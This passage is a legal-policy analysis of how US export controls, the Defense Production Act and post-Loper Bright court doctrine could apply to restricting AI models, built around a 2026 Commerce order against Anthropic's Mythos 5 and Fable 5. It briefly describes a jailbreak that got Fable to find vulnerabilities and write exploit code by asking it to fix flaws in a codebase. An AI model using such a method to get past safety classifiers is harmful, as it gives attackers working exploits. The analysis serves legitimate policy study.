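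Lutnick partly relented on June 26. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again, but Fable stayed offline. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means an item ends up with someone who shouldn't have it. Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic never sued, although one of its customers did.

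### How serious the flaw was

Sacks's defense of the order depended on the jailbreak giving Fable users all of Mythos's capabilities, which would have been a serious danger. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic said that the jailbreak fell far short of this. In its June 12 statement, it said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On June 30, Anthropic gave a fuller account, saying that Amazon researchers had used the method to identify several vulnerabilities and that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

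Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable.

These tests are the best public evidence about the flaw, and they favor Anthropic. But the company ran them itself with a great deal at stake, and its first statement didn't mention the exploit code. The government has published no evidence that would let anyone check its claims. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Lutnick had experts in his own department who might have advised against the order.

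Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Supporters of the order can fairly argue that government pressure sped up the fix, but that doesn't mean both models had to go offline worldwide while Anthropic worked on it.

The two sides may also have disagreed about what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, which Anthropic's defense assumes, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. Under a capability-based standard, officials can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available tools have the same ability.

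Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the capability-based standard, because nobody can take a capability back after it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The standard is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But it would cover nearly every advanced model, and Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. As far as the public evidence shows, the order did little to stop foreign hackers from finding these particular flaws, because they could have used a Chinese model that Commerce had no power to switch off.

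### The statute and the regulation behind the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Commerce gave: section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on "emerging and foundational technologies", and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on foreign military intelligence. Commerce needs only one of them to be valid.

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* lets the Secretary impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes the June letter well. However, the Secretary can do this only for technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. Several agencies must take part in that process and consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether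 controls would work. They must also allow a period for public comment.

Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released the models, which left no time for public comment on them. Commerce could argue that the government had already identified advanced AI as a class, or that interim controls are meant for the period before the identification process is finished. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the text, which lists interim controls as one way of controlling technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

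Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using that section to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay omits this limit. Export control law generally has no equivalent of the amendment, but because of this limit a company could use the informational-materials argument against this half of the June order too. The amendment's exception for exports that the government already controls may not help Commerce, because neither model was under export control before the letter.

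The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires exporters to get a license for anything intended for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. The organizations it names include Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with such an organization.

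Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding this risk. But it knows of no precedent for turning a rule about certain countries into a license requirement for every foreign person.

The government's best reply would rely on the risk of diversion. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account in Canada under a false name, and Anthropic couldn't tell that account from any other. The risk would then extend to every account, not just those in Russia. This argument is decent and fits the language Lutnick used when he lifted the controls. But it would make the list of countries almost meaningless for any online service. It also doesn't explain why the order exempted Americans, since the same officer could pretend to be one.

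Neither provision would help much against an ordinary criminal gang. A hacker who wants ransom money isn't military intelligence, and section 4817 depends on a slow process of identifying technologies. Both provisions also apply only if Anthropic was exporting something, which could be the weights, the model's answers, or access to the model.

### Weights

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export control law. A company that sends a copy abroad has sent something out of the country, much as if it had emailed a blueprint. But the government still has to show what kind of item the weights are. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never said what that other item was. The regulations list "models" among the forms technology can take, along with diagrams and blueprints, but the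 word has been there since at least 1996 and didn't refer to AI.

The government could instead classify the weights as software, but this would make foreign employees' access harder to control. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Weights are closer to object code because people can't read them. If courts agreed, a foreign engineer in California could work with the weights without a license.

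Controlling the weights of a hosted model would achieve little, because ordinary users never receive them. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who Rozenshtein notes might include researchers needed to fix the flaw. The June order did shut the foreign employees out for two weeks.

A control on weights would be more relevant if a foreign government stole them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) treats the hacker, not the unwitting victim, as causing the release. A company would be responsible if it conspired with the thief or stored the technology knowing someone would steal it. Export law therefore puts little pressure on AI companies to protect their weights, and foreign spies are unlikely to worry about violating it.

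The Biden-era control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also limited chip exports to many countries. It gave the weights of advanced models their own classification, 4E091. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Some lawyers describe the rule as rescinded and others as unenforced. Either way, Commerce had no working control on weights when it wanted to act in June 2026. If the rule has not been formally rescinded, Commerce might be able to resume enforcing part of it faster than it could write a new one.

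### Published weights and the Bernstein cases

Officials would also have difficulty using the EAR to stop a developer from publishing weights, because the regulations don't apply to technology or software that is "published". Unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public, such as on a public website, with no restrictions on passing it on.

When BIS rewrote this definition in 2016, one commenter complained that a company could free technology from control just by publishing it, and another called internet posting a loophole. BIS kept the definition and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the regulations. The Diffusion Rule also did not restrict open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this is because copies are hard to contain once they are public.

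If BIS learned of a planned release and sent the developer a letter the day before, it could argue that the letter was binding because the weights weren't published yet. The developer would reply that the exclusion for published material exists to protect the act of publishing, and would be useless if officials could always block publication beforehand. No court has ruled on this question for AI models.

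Commerce could try to change the rule. It already controls some published encryption software through an exception left over from the legal disputes of the 1990s. Under that exception, encryption source code may be controlled in electronic form even though a printed book containing the same code is not.

The best known of those disputes involved Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he would need an arms export license. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. The government then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged Commerce's rules as well.

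A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and allowed no meaningful review in court.

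The decision is a weak precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question. But another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

An AI developer couldn't rely completely on these cases. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expression, and weights are much harder to defend as expression than source code written for people to read. But the panel's criticism of the licensing procedure applies well to the June order. Commerce published no standard for granting a license, and BIS adopted a presumption of denial. A court that accepted weights as speech would have serious doubts about a similar letter to an open-weight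 developer.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic itself might have used the published-information exclusion, because so many people could use Fable. This seems unlikely to work on its own, since nobody outside the company could obtain or share a copy of the model. The exclusion would be more useful as a fallback if Commerce insists that using Fable amounts to receiving it. Anthropic could then answer that, by that standard, it had already given the model to the public on June 9.

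### Dangerous outputs

Under a narrower theory, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, the model's answers are the export when they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a written exchange of technology with a foreign person counts as a release. A model can give a user detailed instructions for a controlled cyber tool without leaving its server.

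The theory would justify an order to block particular kinds of help. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the June letter instead applied to the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build. An answer that nobody has requested yet is also only potential technology.

To defend a total ban on foreign users, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so Commerce had to block both. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. If weaker public models gave the same answers, banning Fable's answers would be hard to justify.

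Even a narrow order would be hard to write. The same description of a software flaw helps a defender repair it and an attacker exploit it, and Amazon's researchers reportedly got their results by asking for repairs. Much security information is also already public, and the EAR don't control published information, no matter who repeats it. Commerce would have the best chance with an order limited to outputs that are clearly dangerous and unavailable elsewhere, such as a working attack on a particular power company's control system.

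### Access to a hosted model

The June order depended on the broadest theory, that merely letting a foreign person use the model is an export. For a user in Canada, Commerce has to show that the model left the country, although only the model's answer was sent abroad. For a Canadian living in Boston, Commerce has to show a release, which normally means an inspection or exchange that reveals technology or source code.

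In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it harder for itself to argue that using a model counts as a release of technology. Its rule that year excluded potential access from the definition of a release, and the bureau wrote in the same rule that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily reveal the technology behind it. A Fable user can't inspect the weights at all, so the case for a release is weaker than it would be for someone walking through a factory.

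BIS has taken a similar view of cloud software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use as outside export controls if the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the June order, and companies had relied on them for years. BIS can change its interpretation, but a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to notify the industry.

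Commerce's most likely defense is still that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues, by analogy to object code, that the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't turn access to it into a release. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy is strongest for foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

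Distillation would justify a narrow order better than a broad one. Commerce could point to a foreign laboratory that had sent millions of systematic queries and argue that Anthropic should stop serving it. Even then, a court might doubt that the laboratory had received Anthropic's technology, because it would have a new model with new weights. The distillation argument gives Commerce very little reason to cut off ordinary foreign users, such as an accountant in Toronto who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

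### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the June order, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let Commerce restrict a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the text in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*.

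The sponsors were thinking mainly about chips. China can't buy the most advanced American chips, but its companies can rent time on them in data centers elsewhere. In the debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Representative Mike Lawler said existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Representative Gabe Amo said the laws don't "explicitly" cover it. Another sponsor gave the example of foreigners reaching tools designed for offensive cyber operations, which is close to what officials feared from Fable.

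The debate is awkward for Commerce, which claimed in June that it already had much of the power the House thought it lacked, but it doesn't prove that the order was illegal. Congress wrote ECRA in 2018, and a court isn't bound by what members of a later House believed about it. Legislators also sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and Amo's word "explicitly" is consistent with that.

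The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The Lobby lists a separate Senate version, introduced in December 2025, in the same committee. If neither becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing, according to Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026). The regulation covers computing power, so it doesn't settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

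The Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap for hosted models as well as chips, if Commerce could show that the model was an item under its control. It would not fix the other problems with the June order. The Secretary would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill also sets no standard of evidence for finding a serious risk and no time limit on a restriction.

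### Controls on services and on particular users

Commerce could already restrict some uses of AI under Section 744.6 of the EAR, which covers what Americans and American companies do as well as what they export. They may not support the development, production or use of certain foreign weapons, and CSET describes "support" as including any service that might help. BIS can also tell a company that a particular activity needs a license. In December 2022, Congress expanded the underlying power to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally, but BIS had not yet added the change to its regulations when CSET wrote.

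This control suits a hosted model better than the provisions Commerce used in June. If officials believed that a foreign weapons program was using Fable, they could tell Anthropic that serving those accounts required a license. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone had received the model. CSET argues that such controls avoid First Amendment problems because they regulate a person's activity rather than information. That seems overstated for an AI service whose main activity is supplying information. Still, an order covering a few accounts linked to a weapons program would be much easier to defend than one covering every foreigner.

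For a danger that isn't limited to particular users, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds in 0Y521, a holding category for items that the Commerce Control List doesn't yet cover. The same rule would apply to every company with a model above the thresholds, which would answer much of the complaint about favoritism. BIS would have to work out the thresholds first, so this would be more useful a week into a crisis than at the start.

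Neither approach applies when an American uses an American model to attack an American target. Export controls can't restrict activity that is entirely within the United States and involves no foreign persons. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy since the June order to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can distinguish American users from foreign ones by the time the next letter arrives, the same order would leave the model available to every American customer, including anyone who knows the jailbreak.

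## Whether the Defense Production Act can restrict AI

The President can use the Defense Production Act on an American company with no foreign users or property, without declaring an emergency first, so it might apply where sanctions and export controls don't. But Congress passed it in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and using it to switch off an AI system would run against its main purpose, which is to make companies produce things.

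### What Titles I and VII allow

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I. Its main provision, Justia's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4511*, gives the President three of them:

- The President can make a company perform a government contract before its other work. An AI company would have to answer the government's requests first, for example.
- The President can make a company accept such a contract, after finding that it is capable of doing the work.
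- The President can allocate goods, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

The government regularly uses its power to put its own orders first, including orders for software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers the other two powers largely untested. During the Korean War, officials divided aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they redirected vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who describes the allocation wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no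 one is watching". Baker found that the government had barely used allocation since the Korean War.

Law professor Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act seems to provide for fairly heavy-handed control of the economy. But according to the notes Justia prints with the statute, Congress ended the allocation power over civilian markets in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, except in special cases.

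The President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense before controlling its general distribution to civilians. The President must also find that the defense effort can't otherwise get what it needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and lets the President collect information from companies. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. The Trump administration has mostly used the Act this way. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. Subsidies can't shut down a model, so an AI restriction would have to come from Title I.

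### Whether the Act can make a company stop

A priority order is a poor way to stop an activity because the government has to order a product or service. Officials could try to order so much computing that a company had no servers left for other customers. But they would have to pay for all of it and explain how leaving the servers idle helped the national defense.

Allocation is more promising because it always takes supplies away from somebody. A radio factory that lost its copper in 1951 had to make fewer radios. The Commerce Department's allocation rules (section 700.33) go further and let the department, in some circumstances, direct a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid particular uses of it.

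Those circumstances normally involve a shortage. For example, the government stops one use of copper so that it can go to a more important one. If officials switched off a dangerous model, they would free up a lot of computing power, but that wouldn't be why they did it.

The government's best answer is that the Act defines "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Preventing an AI-assisted attack on the power grid fits that definition easily. Officials could also rely on the Act's words "upon such conditions" to let a company offer its model only after fixing a jailbreak.

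This is a reasonable reading of both phrases, but it stretches the meaning of "allocate" too far. Allocating something usually means dividing it among users, and an order that withholds a model from everyone doesn't divide it. Judges who expect Congress to speak clearly before it grants a power of great economic importance would probably want more than a few broad words in a law about production.

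Congress has also added a special power to the Act for one industry. In 1975 it let the President allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies, provided the President first makes a separate set of findings (GovInfo reproduces the subsection). It has added no similar power for AI.

Any order aimed at a model faces the further difficulty that models aren't scarce in the way a material like copper is. Two customers can use the same model at once if there are enough servers. Weights are even less scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them almost for free. The Act therefore offers very little support for an order against publishing weights. It fits computing power much better, because chips and data centers are limited and a chip working for one customer isn't available to another.

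### An order to move data-center capacity

Suppose an AI-assisted attack has damaged the power grid, and utilities and defense contractors urgently need computing power to search their own software for the same flaws. The Commerce Department orders the large cloud providers to reserve a fifth of their AI chips for this work for 30 days. It tells them to take the capacity from customers who run autonomous AI agents and haven't verified their identities, so the order also takes computing power away from some possible attackers.

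The government would need to establish three things:

1. The allocation is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.
2. Priority orders would not be enough. Under the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), the department can allocate only when priority orders can't secure enough supply, or when they would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy.
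3. If the order controls general distribution to civilians, it meets the scarcity test. The President has to make that finding, and Commerce's own rule, in CustomsMobile's *Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market*, requires the Secretary of Commerce to put it in writing.

Under its rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the department would also have to write a plan stating the share of capacity for each purpose, the expected start and end dates, the likely effect on the civilian market, and any steps to soften that effect.

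The national defense finding would be easy to make. Roll Call reports that Trump issued a series of determinations in 2026 declaring natural gas capacity critical, and grid equipment essential, to national defense. Officials then used those determinations to pay for projects, several of which they announced alongside Republicans in contested races. The companies had no reason to sue because they received money. A cloud provider that had to turn away customers might sue, and a judge would then look at the findings more closely.

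It would be safer for the President to make the scarcity finding than to try to avoid it. The government could argue that renting out computing power is a service and so needs no finding, since the finding applies to a "material" while the allocation power also covers services and facilities. But the Act defines materials to include products and the services that go with using them, and a cloud provider is selling the use of chips. Congress also meant to take the government out of most civilian markets in 1953, so judges would probably be reluctant to let it return on the basis of that distinction.

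The choice of customers would be harder to defend. A shortage would justify giving the utilities more chips, but not taking them from this group of customers in particular. An order that took capacity evenly from everyone would be easier to justify as a supply measure, but it would leave the attackers with most of their capacity. If officials kept the group offline after the utilities had all the capacity they needed, the order would lose its basis in the Act.

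The 2014 rule also forbids Commerce from using allocation to ration materials or services "at the retail level". That ban should not cover large business contracts, but someone who rents a few chips with a credit card could fairly claim to be a retail customer.

Even a lawful order wouldn't take effect in the first few hours unless officials had drafted the plan and the findings beforehand. The providers would have to work out which customers were running agents, and those customers could move to a foreign cloud company. The order would be worthwhile if defenders were short of computing power, but it would be a slow way to disarm an attacker and easy to evade.

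### Biden's reporting requirement

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the information-gathering power in Title VII, which is much milder than anything in Title I. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold that the FRONTIER Act would use. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

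Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the requirement "overreach". The legal argument against it was that Title VII lets the government find out whether industry can meet defense needs, while safety test results have more to do with danger to the public. This objection has some force for the safety tests, but it is weaker for reports on training runs and weight security, because the military increasingly depends on these models and has an obvious interest in who can build them and whether a foreign government could steal them. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

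Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, although it doesn't make every demand lawful. Requiring a company to report on a model is a much smaller demand than requiring it to hand the model over or switch it off.

In an emergency, the information power could still be the most useful part of the Act. When Commerce and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the Fable jailbreak was, officials could have used this power to demand the company's test results and account records before deciding whether to restrict the model. A mistaken demand for documents would take up some staff time, but it would do less harm than mistakenly shutting down a model used by customers all over the world.

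### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

Title I was nearly tested in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Defense Secretary Hegseth directed that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

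Hegseth wanted more access to an AI model, but restricting one would raise a closely related legal question, because both depend on how far Title I lets the government change what a company sells. Rozenshtein separates two demands the Pentagon might have been making.

The Pentagon might have wanted the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could then argue that it was asking for the same product, with the same weights and abilities, and that the allocation power lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government, though neither side would win easily.

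A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be more like a demand for a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe the Act lets them force a company to accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees because he thinks that if Congress had intended this, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him, since they let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

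The Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, so the government could argue that it covers retraining a model. But judges have been wary of similar demands. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers, to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act would give officials a stronger position, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question if courts treated training decisions as editorial choices.

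Rozenshtein's distinction also applies to restrictions. Ordering Anthropic to keep offering Fable, but only to vetted organizations, would change the terms of an existing product, while ordering it to retrain Fable with stronger safeguards would require a new one, even though the purpose was safety. Title I better supports the vetting order, which would resemble the arrangement Commerce allowed for Mythos in late June. Officials would still have to show a shortage if that order amounted to controlling the civilian market.

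Hegseth dropped the threat without issuing an order, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had already noticed that the two positions were hard to reconcile, since an order under the Act would have required claiming that the military couldn't do without the company's technology. He also thought Hegseth didn't need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Anthropic held out, but a smaller company facing criminal penalties for disobeying an order might give in.

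### An Act that expires on December 11

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress missed the September 2025 deadline for renewing it, and most of its powers lapsed that autumn before Congress extended them to September 30, 2026.

Congress kept them from lapsing again on that date by putting a short extension into a stopgap spending law. Section 2004 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the deadline to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 on August 8, the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

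The new deadline for renewing the Act falls on the same day that government funding runs out. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on December 7 that negotiators had finished the weekend without a funding deal. Congress will probably renew the Act eventually, as it has many times before. But if it misses the deadline, officials will have no power to issue new priority or allocation orders, however urgent the incident, until the Act is renewed.

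Congress made a few of the Act's provisions permanent. One protects companies from claims for damages when they comply with an order under the Act, which would matter to a cloud provider sued by customers it had cut off. Another lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. AI companies could use such an agreement to share details of a jailbreak or hold back a dangerous feature, even while the rest of the Act has lapsed, but the government couldn't force anyone to join. The other permanent provisions are a ban on using the Act for wage and price controls and the system for reviewing foreign investments.

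### The DPA Modernization Act

A bill pending in the House would renew the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth made his threat. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

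The bill would let the President use some Title I powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on Title I's prioritization powers in general, but the text looks narrower. In the version that Davidson offered in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the condition applies only when the President controls the general distribution of a material to civilians. Such controls would last no more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that it was essential.

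Under that text, the President would need a declared emergency for the data-center order if it controlled the civilian market. This requirement is modest because Presidents can easily declare emergencies, and the one declared in 2015 over foreign cyber activity might already be enough for an attack from abroad. The time limit would do more to keep a temporary allocation from becoming permanent.

The amendment would also delete "or appropriate" from the main provision, so that the President would have to consider an order necessary. That would make an order slightly easier to challenge, although the President would still make that judgment. But the amendment would let the President waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies, so a company could lose its right under Commerce's rules to refuse an order for a product it doesn't make.

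If Congress passed this version, a future defense secretary could still make Hegseth's threat without a declared emergency, because forcing one company to sell to the Pentagon doesn't control the civilian market.

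## How courts read emergency statutes after Loper Bright and the tariff ruling

How far these powers reach often depends on a single word, such as "property" in IEEPA, "release" in export control law or "allocate" in the Defense Production Act. For forty years, judges who found such a word unclear often had to accept the agency's reading of it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright in June 2024, and in February 2026 it ruled that IEEPA didn't authorize President Trump's tariffs. Both decisions help people challenging an AI restriction. They help least against export controls, the tool officials used in June 2026, because Loper Bright rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that law.

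### Chevron's two steps

The old practice came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the polluting equipment in an industrial plant as one source, as if it sat under a single bubble. The Act didn't settle whether states could do this. The Court approved the agency's reading and gave judges two steps to follow in similar cases:

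1. The judge asks whether Congress has directly addressed the question. If its intent is clear, the judge applies it, whatever the agency thinks.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge accepts any permissible reading that the agency offers, even if the judge would have chosen a different one.

In later cases, the Court justified this deference by presuming that Congress leaves gaps in a statute because it wants the agency to fill them. An agency could win deference for a new reading that contradicted its old one. It could even replace a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute with its own. This helped officials who wanted to apply an old statute to a new emergency, since the "creative readings" that Posner and Vermeule describe only had to be reasonable.

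### What Loper Bright changed and kept

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about a fisheries rule, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts rejected the idea that Congress hands a decision to an agency whenever it writes unclearly, because many ambiguities are accidental and sometimes Congress never considered the question. He wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible", since even an ambiguous statute has one best meaning, which judges have to find for themselves.

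Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges can still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. A reading that the agency adopted soon after Congress passed the statute and has held ever since is especially useful.

Congress can also give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally. The APA still requires judges to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially.

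The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, but lower courts still had to apply it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* therefore predicted that the decision would matter much more in the lower courts, where a challenge to an AI order would begin.

### "Release" before and after

The change could matter a great deal in a dispute over the word "release." If a Canadian in Boston gets an answer from a hosted model, Commerce could argue that the company has released its technology to a foreign person, while the company could argue that it has released only an answer.

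Under Chevron, a judge who found the word ambiguous would have asked only whether Commerce's reading was permissible. Commerce would have had a decent chance of winning if it had adopted that reading in a formal regulation, even though, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order points out, it had previously said that potential access is not a release. A private letter to one company might not have earned the same deference, because the Court had added many conditions to Chevron.

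After Loper Bright, the judge has to choose between the two readings. Commerce can still try to persuade the judge, but it told cloud companies for years that remote use generally wasn't an export, which counts against it. The company's reading also seems closer to ordinary English, since people don't usually say that a restaurant has released a recipe by serving the dish.

The government could avoid part of this problem by relying on Commerce's regulations, which define "release". *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept a limited form of deference to agencies' readings of their own ambiguous rules, and *Loper Bright* didn't overrule it. But *Kisor* doesn't protect a new reading that surprises people, as the June letter did. Commerce also can't use a regulation to claim more power than the statute gives it.

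### The President and the APA

*Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so it applies directly only where the APA does. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), an APA suit over the state's loss of a House seat, the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't cover the President's actions. The Act doesn't mention the President, and out of respect for the separation of powers, the Court would not assume Congress meant to include him.

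Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President*, objects that this frees the President from the APA even when his power comes entirely from a statute. Unlike an agency, a President who uses such power to make binding rules doesn't have to explain himself or respond to comments.

Challengers tried to avoid *Franklin* in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing military bases. The appeals court had agreed to review whether the President had complied with the base-closing statute, treating this as a constitutional question. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling and held that review was not available.

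The government has used Franklin to defend sanctions. In 2024, two former Afghan officials whom OFAC had accused of taking millions from US-funded security contracts argued that Loper Bright had changed their case (Trade Law Daily, 2024). The government replied that deference to OFAC comes from the separation of powers, not from Chevron, and that the President isn't an agency (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

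The reply is right about the President, but OFAC is an agency that writes its own regulations and chooses whom to list. A few months after Loper Bright, the appeals court in the Tornado Cash case gave no special weight to OFAC's definition of property. Courts may therefore read the same statute more strictly if the Treasury signs an order against an AI company than if the President does.

Anyone harmed by a presidential order on AI could challenge it by suing the officials who enforce it, as the steel companies challenged Truman's order by suing the Secretary of Commerce, who was carrying it out.

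### The exemption for export controls

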